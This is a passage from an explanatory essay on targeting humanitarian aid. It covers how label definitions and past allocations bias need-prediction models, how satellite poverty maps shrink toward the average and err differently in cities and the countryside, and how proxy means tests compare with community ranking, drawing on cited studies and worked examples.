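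OCHA warned that the lower number reflected "more focused analysis, rather than a reduction in suffering", but not every reader interprets such figures that way. Devex's *Is a worldwide humanitarian crisis slowly starting to ease?* had reported of the previous edition that need had fallen for the second year running. A model is even less likely to distinguish a narrower definition from a real fall in need. If nothing changes in a district but the new definition excludes it, its label changes from "in need" to "not in need". A model retrained on the new labels will give the district a lower priority, so the system's goal changes without anyone editing its objective.

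Planners also narrowed the group they meant to help as they narrowed the count. In June 2025, after the United States cut its aid, the UN "hyper-prioritised" its plans, restricting them to the people with the most severe needs. The number of people targeted fell from 181 million to 116 million, according to ALNAP. The 2026 plans targeted 56% of the people in need, down from the 75% that Lilly and Pearson report for UN plans in 2015.

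OCHA defends the narrowing in *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* as a matter of impartiality. When money is this short, treating every need alike means spending some of it on people who could have waited. Supporters also told ALNAP that humanitarian agencies had drifted into recovery work and public services that development agencies should provide. Lilly and Pearson oppose hyper-prioritisation but accept that more consistent assessments let agencies say with more confidence that aid is going where it is needed most.

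A senior aid official in Somalia told ALNAP that the system was taking from the hungry, in phase 3, to feed the starving, in phases 4 and 5, and expected more phase 3 areas to deteriorate as a result. The charity Concern Worldwide also argues that people who are not in extreme need now will become more vulnerable later if nobody supports them. Lilly and Pearson say that planners often set targets by guessing how much donors will give. They found no statistical evidence that smaller appeals bring in more money. In countries including Chad and Somalia, changes in the amount requested had little effect on the amount received.

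ALNAP also describes a feedback loop in which agencies keep offices in the areas that plans prioritise, and planners consider where agencies are present when deciding whom to target. UNHCR has reduced its presence in around 185 locations, and OCHA reportedly went from 16 sub-offices in Colombia to four. If conditions worsen in a place that agencies have left, agencies are less likely to count or help the people there. In the *Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025), 89 organisations raised a similar concern about gaps in data and aid in countries where the UN is winding down its coordination, including Nigeria, where millions are malnourished.

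The argument from impartiality is a good reason to help the worst-off first, but not to stop counting everyone else. An agency can give some people priority and still publish how many others are in need, using the same definition every year. The 89 organisations welcomed the UN's separate figures for people in need, people in greatest need and people targeted. Designers of a model should also separate need from priority, by training the model on a fixed measure of need and putting the priorities in the allocation rule. They can then change the priorities without changing how the model estimates need.

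### Where aid goes within countries

Designers who distrust official need figures might instead train a model on past aid decisions, assuming that experienced staff sent aid where it was needed. Several economists and political scientists have tested that assumption, mostly on development projects such as roads, clinics and power lines.

Briggs (2015), in *Does Foreign Aid Target the Poorest?*, mapped about 1,400 sites for projects that the World Bank and the African Development Bank approved in 2009 and 2010, across 195 regions in 17 African countries. Using the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), Briggs estimated how many of each country's richest and poorest people lived in each region. Regions with more of the richest people received more aid, but regions with more of the poorest did not. Both banks have a good record of sending money to poor countries, so Briggs suspects that they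 lose control over where it goes once it arrives. The study covers only two years of approvals. A region can also have many rich and many poor people, so a project in a region with many rich people may still help poor families.

Other researchers have found much the same. Öhler and colleagues studied World Bank aid from 2004 to 2014 and found little consistent evidence that it went to regions where more people belonged to the poorest 40% of the population. *The economic efficiency of aid targeting* (BenYishay, DiLorenzo and Dolan, 2022), the source of that summary, also reviews work on single countries. In Nigeria, more aid went to areas where child mortality was already lower. In Kenya, projects from the two banks were concentrated in constituencies where the incumbent had won more votes.

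All of these studies compare places at one time, and places differ in many ways that researchers can't measure. BenYishay and colleagues designed a better test, based on what a donor that cares about need should do when its budget shrinks. For example, two regions might cost the same to serve, with existing public services worth 10 units in the better-off one and 4 in the worse-off one. A donor that has 20 units and wants to equalise the regions should give 7 to the better-off one and 13 to the other, so that both reach 17. With only 10 units, it should give 2 and 8, so that both reach 12. The worse-off region's share of the aid therefore rises from 65% to 80% when the budget is halved.

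The researchers looked for this shift in 23 countries that became too prosperous for the World Bank's cheapest loans between 1995 and 2010, and whose aid then fell sharply. They measured need by night-time lights, population density, remoteness and deaths in conflict, among other things. As budgets shrank, the worse-off areas did not get a larger share, except for those with the most conflict deaths. In six countries they also compared health projects with child mortality, and again found no shift. Higher delivery costs in needy areas did not explain the result. BenYishay and colleagues concede that the Bank may have had other aims, such as winning policy reforms by funding projects where the government wanted them.

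These results show that records of past aid reflect roads, politics and habit as well as need, and someone who has only the records can't separate need from the rest. They don't prove that food aid goes to the wrong districts, because they concern development banks rather than relief agencies, and there are sound reasons to build a power line near a city. However, BenYishay and colleagues cite studies that found political bias in emergency aid too.

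### What a model would copy from past aid

Suppose the agency in the four-district example made its 100,000 transfers last year without a model. Staff found everyone in need in districts A and B, which are easy to reach, but only half of those in need in C and one in eight in D.

| District | Share in need | Share who received aid last year | Rank by need | Rank by past aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
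| A | 20% | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| D | 80% | 10% | 1 | 4 |

*Invented figures. Each district has 100,000 people.*

The agency now trains a model to predict, from a person's district, how likely that person was to receive aid. The model's scores are 40% for B, 30% for C, 20% for A and 10% for D. These scores match the record exactly, so the model passes every test of accuracy against that record. The agency then serves the districts in order of score, and local staff pick out the people in need. B gets 40,000 transfers and C gets the other 60,000. District D, where 80,000 people are in need, gets none.

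This is worse than copying last year's decisions, because staff still reached 10,000 people in D, while a ranked list with a cut-off excludes everyone with a low chance of aid. If the agency retrains the model next year on this year's decisions, the new data will contain no aid recipients in D, and D will stay at the bottom of the list. Any errors in choosing households within B and C would be in addition to this.

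Removing the district names from the data would not solve the problem. A model could produce much the same ranking from distance to the capital, phone coverage or night-time lights, which all tend to correlate with how easy a district is to reach. In a country like those Briggs studied, the model might learn that signs of wealth predict aid and give them a positive weight, even though the system is meant to find the poor.

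Past allocations are still a good label for other predictions, such as what a delivery to D would cost or how many trucks would get through. An agency could use those predictions to plan the delivery after it has decided from separate evidence of need that D should come first.

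## Estimating poverty from satellite images

Satellites photograph every district, including the ones that surveyors can't enter. Over the past decade, researchers have trained models to estimate from these images how poor people are in places where nobody has interviewed them. Governments in Nigeria, Malawi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Togo have used the resulting maps to decide where to give cash. The maps are needed because, as Tan, Wang and colleagues note in *Poverty Mapping* (2026), surveys are "often sparse precisely where deprivation is most severe". But the maps' errors tend to make the poorest places look better off than they are.

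### From survey clusters to a map

The method starts with places whose wealth is known, usually from the DHS household surveys. Interviewers visit 20 to 30 households in each cluster, which is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Researchers use the answers about housing and belongings to give each household a wealth score, then average the scores over the cluster. On the International Wealth Index, for example, a household scores 0 if it has none of the listed assets and 100 if it has all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms.

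Researchers then match each cluster to satellite images of the area. To protect privacy, the DHS shifts the published location of each cluster by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside, so the images have to be wide, often six or seven kilometres across. A computer converts each image into a list of numbers called features. In a method called MOSAIKS, each feature measures how closely an image resembles a small patch taken at random from another image. Comparing an image with patches of city and farmland helps to show how urban or agricultural the area is. Deep learning models instead learn their features during training.

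Next, the researchers fit a model that predicts the wealth score from the features, usually by minimising the average squared error. They test it on clusters kept out of the training data, then apply it to every square of the map.

Economists once relied mainly on the brightness of lights at night to estimate poverty from satellite images, but these lights are dim and vary little in the poorest regions. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) trace the newer approach, which applies machine learning to satellite images, to *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* by Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016). In 2022 Chi, Fang and colleagues extended it to all low- and middle-income countries, using images and mobile connectivity data to estimate wealth in squares 2.4 kilometres across.

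More recent models need fewer survey results. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, first trained a model called Tempov on three million pairs of images without any wealth data. Each pair showed one place in two seasons, so the model learned to ignore seasonal changes such as fields turning green. They then adapted it to predict wealth. In Malawi, Tempov used 144 survey clusters to match rival models that used ten times as many. However, it had also learned from Malawi's full 2008 census, and many countries in crisis have nothing comparable.

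### How accurate the maps are

Researchers usually report accuracy as *R*², the share of the variation between places that the predictions explain. If *Y* is a place's true wealth, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Ȳ* the average wealth of all places, then

*R*² = 1 − [sum of (*Y* − *Ŷ*)²] ÷ [sum of (*Y* − *Ȳ*)²]

*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average everywhere, and negative for anything worse than that. Old data can score below 0. Zheng and colleagues calculate an *R*² of 0.42 between Malawi's 2008 and 2018 censuses, but −0.71 between Mozambique's 2007 and 2017 censuses, so a planner using the old Mozambican figures in 2017 would have done better to assume that every place was average.

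Satellite models do much better than that. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, found *R*² values from 0.56 to 0.76 in eight recent papers, and their own model reached 0.75 in Africa. Tempov scores 0.63 across Africa and as much as 0.87 in Malawi when trained on full census data. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models reliably. Wealth is also one of the easier things to estimate from space. Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, ran 115 experiments on subjects from female literacy to bird diversity, and their method explained about half of the variation on average.

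An *R*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. The typical error is therefore half the standard deviation (the square root of a quarter), or half the typical distance of a place from the average. Errors of this size matter when aid depends on a cut-off. Pettersson and colleagues set a poverty line at 20 points on the 100-point wealth index and classified neighbourhoods by their predicted scores. The model misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it. An agency using that line would have an exclusion error of 20% among neighbourhoods before it began choosing households.

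*R*² also depends on how much the places differ. Suppose a map's typical error is 10 points everywhere. If the standard deviation of wealth is 20 points across the whole country, *R*² is 1 − 10² ÷ 20² = 0.75. If the standard deviation among villages is only 12 points, *R*² among villages is 1 − 10² ÷ 12² = 0.31. The map is equally accurate in both cases, but it is much less useful to an agency choosing among villages.

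*Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Its predictions explain 96% of the variation among the world's provinces, but much of this comes from adding known national averages to the predictions. They explain 52% of the variation within countries.

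### Why the poorest places look less poor

Shrinkage is the tendency of predictions to lie closer to the average than the true values do. It follows from minimising squared error. An image of a very poor village may look much like images of moderately poor villages, which are more common, so the prediction with the smallest expected squared error lies nearer the average.

The size of the effect can be derived from *R*². As with need labels, a model with enough data predicts the average for places with the same features *X*, so *Ŷ* = E(*Y* | *X*). Its errors are then uncorrelated with its predictions, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of true wealth splits into two parts:

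Var(*Y*) = Var(*Ŷ*) + Var(*Y* − *Ŷ*)

Dividing by Var(*Y*) shows that *R*² = Var(*Ŷ*) ÷ Var(*Y*). The covariance of *Ŷ* and *Y*, which measures how far they move together, is also equal to Var(*Ŷ*), because the errors add nothing to it. The slope of the line that relates predictions to true values is therefore

Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y*) ÷ Var(*Y*) = Var(*Ŷ*) ÷ Var(*Y*) = *R*²

If wealth and its predictions are jointly normally distributed, with average μ, the average prediction for places whose true wealth is *y* is

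μ + *R*² × (*y* − μ)

A model with an *R*² of 0.75 places areas that are two standard deviations below the mean, on average, only 1.5 standard deviations below it (0.75 × 2). If the mean score is 40 and the standard deviation is 15, areas that actually score 10 get an average prediction of 17.5.

Measured shrinkage is close to this. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud trained models on about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025). The models had an *R*² of 0.74 to 0.76 and a slope of 0.79.

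A model can shrink its predictions and still be right on average about the places it gives a particular score. In the example above, places with a prediction of 17.5 do average 17.5. But some of them are poorer than predicted and others are better off, and the poorest lose out.

Predictions shrink towards the average of the training data, which may differ from the national average. If surveyors mostly reached better-off districts, as in the four-district example, the model's estimates of need in poorer districts will tend to be too low.

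### Effects on the four districts

Suppose a model's predictions of need in the four districts lie halfway between the true figures and the 50% average. As before, the agency divides its 100,000 transfers in proportion to predicted need, and local staff can tell exactly who is in need.

| District | True need | Predicted need | Transfers | Share of people in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 17,500 | 88% |
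| B | 40% | 45% | 22,500 | 56% |
| C | 60% | 55% | 27,500 | 46% |
| D | 80% | 65% | 32,500 | 41% |

*Invented figures. Each district has 100,000 people.*

The predictions rank the districts correctly and add up to the correct national total of 200,000 people in need. An agency that checked only the ranking and the total would miss that a person in need in A is more than twice as likely to receive aid as one in D. If the agency helped only districts where at least 70% of people were in need, D would qualify on the true figures but not on the predicted ones, and no district would receive aid.

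Shrinkage this strong occurs in Mexico, where the satellite estimates by Sherman and colleagues have about half the standard deviation of census figures. The slope from regressing the estimates on the census figures equals the ratio of their standard deviations multiplied by their correlation. Since the correlation can't exceed 1, the slope is at most about a half, so the estimates lie on average at least about halfway from the census figures to the mean.

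The ranking stays the same only if the predictions for all four districts move toward the average by about the same proportion. If the images of D contained so little information that its prediction moved nine-tenths of the way to the average, D would be predicted at 53%, below C at 55%.

### Errors within cities and within the countryside

A poverty map can look accurate nationally because it distinguishes cities, which tend to be richer, from the countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested how accurate maps are within urban and rural areas separately. For each of ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States, they trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed regions and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits.

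The measure of accuracy was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put places in the right order and 0 if the predicted and actual orders are unrelated. Across countries, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban regions, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural regions. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural figures was clearly below the national figure. Much of the models' skill seems to come from recognising built-up areas. In eight of the countries, a model that predicted only whether a region was urban had a rank correlation 0.07 to 0.26 lower than the wealth model's.

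The models also underestimated wealth in urban areas and overestimated it in rural areas, as expected from shrinkage. The effect on rankings varied by country. In five countries, the models ranked rural regions as richer than they were, while in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States they ranked them as poorer. In Honduras and Indonesia, the difference between urban and rural areas was too small to be sure of.

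Aiken and colleagues then simulated a programme that gives aid to the poorest fifth of regions. Nationwide, 54% to 71% of the regions selected were in the poorest fifth. Because the programme selects as many regions as are eligible, its inclusion and exclusion errors are equal, at 29% to 46%. The share of correct selections was 38% to 73% when the programme selected only among rural regions and 46% to 65% when it selected only among urban regions.

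In eight countries, rural areas got one to five percentage points less of the nationwide aid than they would have with the true wealth figures. In the Philippines and the United States, they got two to three points more. To find out why, the researchers added random errors of the same overall size to the true figures and repeated the simulation. In those two countries, the random errors moved aid away from rural areas, while the satellite errors moved it towards them, so inaccuracy in general can't explain the result. The likely cause is that the models associate buildings with wealth and so miss poor people in cities.

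Aiken and colleagues suggest that this happens where the link between cities and wealth is weak, as it is in both countries. But the link is about as weak in India as in the United States, and in India rural areas lost aid. A government therefore can't assume which way its own map will be biased, and needs to check the map against a survey.

### Corrections and their cost

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. The first adds a fixed amount to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average matches the survey. This often brought the division of aid closer to the right one, but it overcorrected in Mexico, and it can make things worse in countries like the Philippines, where the main problem is missing the urban poor. The second sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural regions, so that each group gets the share of aid that the survey data indicate. This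 worked in every country, as expected, because the test regions were a random sample from the same country as the training regions.

Both repairs require the agency to know whether each region on the map is urban. When the researchers predicted this from satellite images instead, the improvement largely disappeared. Neither repair helps the agency choose among villages, because one shifts every rural prediction by the same amount and the other applies the same cut-off to all of them, so the villages stay in the same order.

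Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud address shrinkage directly. Their simpler method uses survey clusters kept out of the training data to fit a straight line, prediction = *k* × true value + *m*, and then reverses it:

corrected value = (prediction − *m*) ÷ *k*

In the four-district example, *k* is 0.5 and *m* is 25, so the 65% predicted for D becomes (65 − 25) ÷ 0.5 = 80%, the true figure. The researchers developed the method to measure the effects of aid projects. If *k* is 0.75, a project that raises a wealth score by 4 points will appear to raise it by only 3 points on an uncorrected map.

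Tweedie's correction adjusts predictions using their distribution. In tests on averages over areas roughly the size of a county, it raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 would mean no shrinkage, and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In areas with at least 100 clusters, the slope rose to 0.99.

The four-district example makes the straight-line method look better than it would on real data, because shrinkage is the only error in its predictions. Real predictions also contain other errors, which stretching enlarges. If wealth is normally distributed, about 23 in every 1,000 places lie more than two standard deviations below average. With an *R*² of 0.75, the uncorrected map puts about 10 there, and the stretched map about 42. Stretching also raises the average squared error by a third, which lowers *R*² from 0.75 to 0.67.

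Another remedy is to change the loss function. In a 2022 study of electricity access, Ratledge and colleagues divided places into fifths by wealth and added a penalty to the usual squared error:

loss = average squared error + λ × (largest squared average error in any fifth)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, which counts against a model that consistently overestimates the wealth of the poorest fifth, even if that fifth adds little to the overall error. When Pettersson and colleagues trained models this way, the slope rose from 0.79 to 0.99, but *R*² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. A team choosing by *R*² alone would reject the model that estimates wealth in the poorest places more accurately on average.

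Which version an agency should use depends on how it allocates aid. If it helps the 50 poorest districts, the straight-line correction won't change which districts it chooses, because their order stays the same. The correction can help an agency that divides money in proportion to need, provided predictions shrink as much in surveyed places as in unsurveyed ones. If images contain less information about remote districts, a value of *k* estimated in more accessible districts will correct the remote ones too little. Pettersson and colleagues warn users not to treat corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

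### The case for using the maps

The realistic alternative to a flawed map is often no local data at all. When Covid-19 reached Nigeria, the government wanted to give emergency cash to poor people but had no comprehensive register of them. The latest DHS covered 40,427 households, but none in 86.2% of the country's 8,808 wards, the smallest administrative areas. Smythe and Blumenstock tested whether a satellite-based map, trained partly on that survey, could fill the gap. They checked the map against a survey of 22,110 households that had not been used to make it.

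The map's correlation with the separate survey was 0.79 in wards that the DHS covered and 0.76 in those it didn't. The researchers then simulated a programme that selected whole wards and gave one transfer each to 7.3 million people, a number equal to a tenth of Nigeria's poor. Selecting wards with the map would have reached nearly a million more poor people than using the DHS alone, with estimates filled in for the missing wards. The share of transfers that went to poor people was 92% with the map and 79% with the DHS.

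The map cut inclusion error from 21% to 8%, but exclusion error fell only from 92% to 91% because the budget was so small. The map did less well for the extremely poor, who live all over the country. In a similar programme for them, 41% of transfers reached the right people with the map, compared with 31% using the DHS.

The map's advantage comes from covering wards that the DHS did not visit. In wards with survey data, choosing by the survey was as accurate as choosing by the map, and for whole states the survey was better. The size of the advantage also depends on how one fills the gaps in the survey. A more favourable method raised the DHS from 79% to 87%, still short of the map. Smythe and Blumenstock say that maps should not replace surveys, because nobody could have trained this map without survey data.

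The Nigerian government adopted the map and began paying recipients in January 2021, eventually reaching one million. The programme was for the urban poor, but these results are for the whole country. In the ten-country study, which used a different model, predictions were less accurate among urban regions than among rural ones in seven countries, including Nigeria.

The UN publishes official Human Development Index figures only for whole countries. Sherman and colleagues used satellite images to train a model on provinces, then estimated the index for 61,530 municipalities around the world. Their model is a weighted sum of image features. The same weights apply to an area of any size, so researchers can learn them from provinces and use them for municipalities.

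In a simulated programme for the tenth of Mexicans with the lowest index, using the municipal estimates instead of provincial averages raised the share of correctly chosen recipients from 32% to 44%. More than half of the recipients would still be the wrong people. Only Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia had municipal figures to check the estimates against, and none of them resembles a country in the middle of a war or a famine. The estimates explained 29%, 20% and 53% of the variation within provinces in the three countries, respectively.

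A study covered in DW's *Satellites add a new layer to global poverty data* (2026) sorted each country's people into fifths by level of development. When the researchers used municipal estimates instead of provincial figures, 58% of the world's population fell into a different fifth. DW reported more broadly that official data put these people in the wrong development tier, but the municipal estimates are themselves predictions, so some people may have been in the right fifth to begin with.

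### Where the models still fail

An agency can't use the Nigerian result to predict how well a map will perform in districts too dangerous to survey. The DHS is a representative sample that misses most wards only because it covers a limited number of places, so their data are closer to missing at random. Wards cut off by fighting may differ from surveyed ones in ways that a map trained elsewhere can't capture. Even in Nigeria, the map was less accurate in very remote areas.

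Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, looked for weaknesses in models that map poverty in East Africa. Their models overestimated living standards in poor regions, rural areas and places that depended on a single industry, and underestimated them in richer, more urban and more diverse economies. The researchers also tried models that take account of location, including some that let the relationship between wealth and the input data vary from place to place. These were more accurate overall but only marginally better where the ordinary models did worst. Ru and colleagues conclude that the remedy is more representative training data and better satellite indicators of rural poverty.

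Predictions can also be less reliable in countries missing from a model's training data. Zheng and colleagues tested Tempov on such countries in Africa and found that it still predicted the pattern of wealth well, with a squared correlation above 0.65, but predicted the overall level less reliably. Such a map could help an agency decide which districts of an unsurveyed country to visit first, but it would be a poor basis for dividing a budget between that country and its neighbours or for applying a fixed poverty line. Pettersson and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called SAFE for acting on a map only where its prediction intervals are clear and sending surveyors to the remaining places.

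Even an accurate wealth map may be a poor guide to hunger. In the Human Development Index study, satellite features explained 56% of the variation in provincial income within countries but only 5% of the variation in life expectancy. Sabina Alkire, who directs Oxford University's poverty research centre and was not involved in the study, told DW that "an undernourished child isn't visible from nightlights". Many wealth maps also combine images from about three years to avoid clouds. A family whose harvest failed last month may still have its metal roof and radio, and its village's score will stay the same.

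## Selecting households with a proxy means test

A poverty map gives every household in a village the same score. Governments and aid agencies often use a proxy means test to choose among households. This formula estimates a household's living standard from things that are easy to observe, such as its roof, its size and its belongings. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries select people for social programmes this way, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

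### From a survey to a list of recipients

An ordinary means test compares a family's income with a limit. In poor countries most people work informally, so the government has no record of what they earn, and a family could easily understate it. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) describes how governments estimate income instead.

Interviewers first survey a sample of households, recording what each one consumes along with traits that a visitor can check. This survey doesn't decide who gets aid, so families have little reason to lie. Analysts then fit a regression that predicts consumption from the traits, usually in logarithms:

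log consumption = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

Each *x* is a trait, each β is its weight, and *e* is whatever the traits don't explain. Suppose a metal roof has a weight of 0.2 and each child a weight of −0.1. A metal roof then raises predicted consumption by about 22%, and each child lowers it by about 10%. A family with a metal roof and four children gets the same score as a family with a thatched roof and two.

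In the registration drive that follows, enumerators go from door to door, often to millions of homes, and record only the traits. A computer uses the weights to score each household, and the programme pays every household whose score is below a cut-off, usually the same amount. Governments tend to keep the weights secret so that families can't tailor their answers, but this also prevents a rejected family from checking its score.

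Households that the enumerators miss have no score. If enumerators register 85% of poor households and the formula selects 57% of those, the programme reaches 48% of poor households. Its records will show an exclusion error of 43%, but the true figure is 52%.

### How the two errors depend on the budget

If *S* households are selected, *E* are eligible and *H* are both, the two error rates are

- inclusion error = 1 − *H*/*S*
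- exclusion error = 1 − *H*/*E*

When *S* equals *E*, the two errors are equal, because every ineligible household on the list takes the place of an eligible one. When the budget covers fewer households than are eligible, exclusion error is larger, and it can't fall below 1 − *S*/*E* however good the formula is.

The table shows one formula applied to 1,000 households, 200 of them poor. The formula has an *R*² of 0.5, and log consumption is normally distributed.

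| Households selected | Poor households among them | Inclusion error | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30% | 65% |
| 117 (all those predicted to be poor) | 78 | 33% | 61% |
| 200 | 114 | 43% | 43% |
| 400 | 166 | 59% | 17% |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 200 | 80% | 0% |

*Calculated example. The ranking of households is the same in every row.*

The same formula can therefore produce exclusion errors of 65% and 17%, and readers can learn little about its quality from either figure unless they also know how many households the programme could pay.

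*AllotNet* (2026) reports the same effect in real humanitarian surveys, using a different kind of score. In Kismayo, a city in Somalia, 641 of the surveyed households had poor diets, judged by what they had eaten in the past week. Selecting the top-ranked 15% of all households, about 173, missed 75% of those with poor diets, and only 6% of the households selected had better diets. Even a perfect ranking would have missed 73% with 173 places, so almost all of the exclusion came from the budget. When 641 households were selected, matching the number with poor diets, both error rates were 18%. In Cox's Bazar, the district of Bangladesh that hosts most Rohingya refugees, both were 48.5% when the numbers were matched in the same way. The ranking there was poor, and 60% of the households had gaps in their data.

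Studies also define inclusion error in two ways. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), which tests formulas in Indonesia, divides the number of non-poor recipients by the total number of recipients, as the table does. Hanna and Olken divide it by the number of non-poor households. When the programme in the table selects 200 households, 86 of them are not poor, so its inclusion error is 43% by the first definition and 11% by the second.

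### Errors in Africa, Indonesia and Peru

The best-known critical test is *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018), which fitted formulas to household surveys from nine African countries and compared the predictions with households' actual consumption. The standard formula filtered out many of the non-poor but also excluded many of the poor. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) gives average errors of about 37% for inclusion and 72% for exclusion.

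If 63% of the households selected were poor, and they made up 28% of all poor households, the formula selected fewer than half as many households as were poor (0.28 ÷ 0.63 = 0.44). This figure is approximate because the errors are averages over nine countries, but it suggests that much of the exclusion came from placing too few households below the line, not only from ranking them wrongly. A programme with money left over could raise its cut-off and miss fewer poor households, but its inclusion error would rise.

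Hanna and Olken used surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a formula for each country to half of its households, using 82 traits in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, and tested it on the other half. The formulas explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in consumption. To reach 80% of the intended recipients, the governments would also have had to pay between 22% and 31% of everyone else.

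These are simulations in which every household has a score. Indonesia's actual cash programme of 2005 and 2006 combined a proxy means test with lists from neighbourhood leaders, and aimed to pay the poorest third of households. The World Bank estimated that the programme missed 47% of those households and that 45% of the money went to households outside the poorest third.

Errors in the consumption survey usually make proxy means tests look more accurate than they are when the poverty line is a fixed amount of money, according to *A very poor means test?*, CERDI's summary of research by the economist Jules Gazeaud. The errors make little difference when the line is relative, such as the poorest fifth, because they barely change how households rank.

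Newer methods have not displaced the test. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) describes a 2025 working paper on Bangladesh by Emily Aiken and four co-authors. In that study, a proxy means test built with machine learning found 52% of the poorest households, and a cheaper method based on phone records found 32%. Pritadrajati also warns that average accuracy can rise while a programme keeps missing households with little or no data.

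### Why the formula overestimates the poorest

Like the satellite models, the regression shrinks its predictions towards the average, about halfway if *R*² is 0.5. It also relies on traits that change slowly, so a family with a large house still looks well off just after its breadwinner falls ill.

The formula can miss households just below the poverty line more often than very poor ones. In a field experiment in Indonesia, it missed 55% of households just below the line, where a small error is enough to push a household over the cut-off, and 48% of very poor households. But the formula's largest overestimates of living standards are among the very poor, and missing one of these households leaves a greater need unmet. If a programme bases payments on predicted need, even the very poor households it selects will tend to get too little.

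Brown and colleagues therefore tried methods that concentrate on the poor, including quantile regression, and these generally did better. Ordinary regression treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A quantile regression aimed at the poorest fifth penalises them differently:

- if the prediction is too high, loss = 0.8 × the error
- if the prediction is too low, loss = 0.2 × the error

Training now penalizes overestimating a family's living standard four times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount, so the predictions fall. In the 1,000-household example, the number of households predicted to be poor rises from 117 to 364. Exclusion error falls from 61% to 21%, and inclusion error rises from 33% to 56%.

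In that example the change lowers every prediction by the same amount, so the households stay in the same order. An agency with money for exactly 200 households would select the same 200. With real data the order can change, because a trait such as owning a goat may distinguish the poor from the very poor without distinguishing the poor from the rich. When someone reports that a poverty-focused formula has cut exclusion error, it is worth checking whether the formula identified poor households more accurately or only selected more households.

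Yamin changed how the money was divided but kept the same formula. The usual rule treats predictions as exact and gives the most to the households predicted to fall furthest below the poverty line. Many of these predicted gaps are partly noise, so Yamin's rule replaces each one with the average true gap expected for a household with that prediction and margin of error. In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule on the same budget. The effect on the depth of poverty was much smaller, with the new rule needing only 6.7% less spending to reduce the average poverty gap by the same amount.

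### Asking the neighbours

Neighbours know things that a formula can't capture, such as who has fallen ill, but they may also favour their friends. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and colleagues, 2012) compared a proxy means test with residents' own rankings in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each. The government was giving some households a one-off payment of about $3 and had fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood. In a random third of the neighbourhoods, it chose recipients using a proxy means test based on 49 traits. In another third, residents met and ranked every household from poorest to best-off by pinning name cards along a string. In the last third, residents ranked the households, and the government then applied the test to those ranked among the poorest.

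The researchers had surveyed the consumption of about nine households in each neighbourhood before the programme began. They counted a household as an error if it was poor and got nothing, or was not poor and got the money. The test had an error rate of 30%, and the other two methods each had an error rate of 33%. Most of the difference came from households near the poverty line. For the very poor, community selection did at least as well as the test, though the estimate is too imprecise to show that it did better.

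A difference of three points has little effect on poverty. When the researchers simulated paying each selected household about $10 a month, the share of people in poverty fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the test and to 32.0% with community selection, a gap small enough to be chance. The community meetings cost $65 per neighbourhood and the test cost $146, or $110 and $153 with residents' time included.

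Residents were much happier with the community's choices and made 60% fewer complaints. Favouritism was less of a problem than many economists expect. The researchers randomly restricted half of the meetings to local leaders, and these were as accurate as the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to get on the list when the community chose than when the formula did. Fatigue did more harm. At the start of a meeting, residents ranked households more accurately than the test did, but their ranking got worse as the meeting went on.

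The residents also seem to have defined poverty differently from the government. They ranked widows as poorer than other households with the same consumption, probably because widows have less capacity to earn. By the government's definition this is an error, but an agency trying to reach families that can't cope with the next shock might prefer the residents' definition. The residents' rankings work only within a neighbourhood, because nobody at the meeting can judge whether their poorest family is worse off than one in the next district. The experiment also took place in settled communities, with $3 at stake, and newly displaced strangers in a camp might rank each other less well.

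### Targeted or universal aid

If governments knew everyone's income, ending poverty would look cheap. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) quotes a journalist's estimate that the world's poor fall short of the poverty line by roughly what Americans spend on lottery tickets. In practice, targeting is expensive because nobody knows everyone's income. Nicholas Freeland, a social protection consultant, has called the proxy means test "administratively costly, morally reprehensible and socially divisive". Some critics would replace it with universal aid, which pays everyone the same amount, or categorical aid, which pays everyone in an easily checked group, such as young children or the elderly.

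Hanna and Olken defend it on the ground that it gives more to the poor per dollar. They held the budget fixed and scored each possible cut-off by the total welfare it produced, using

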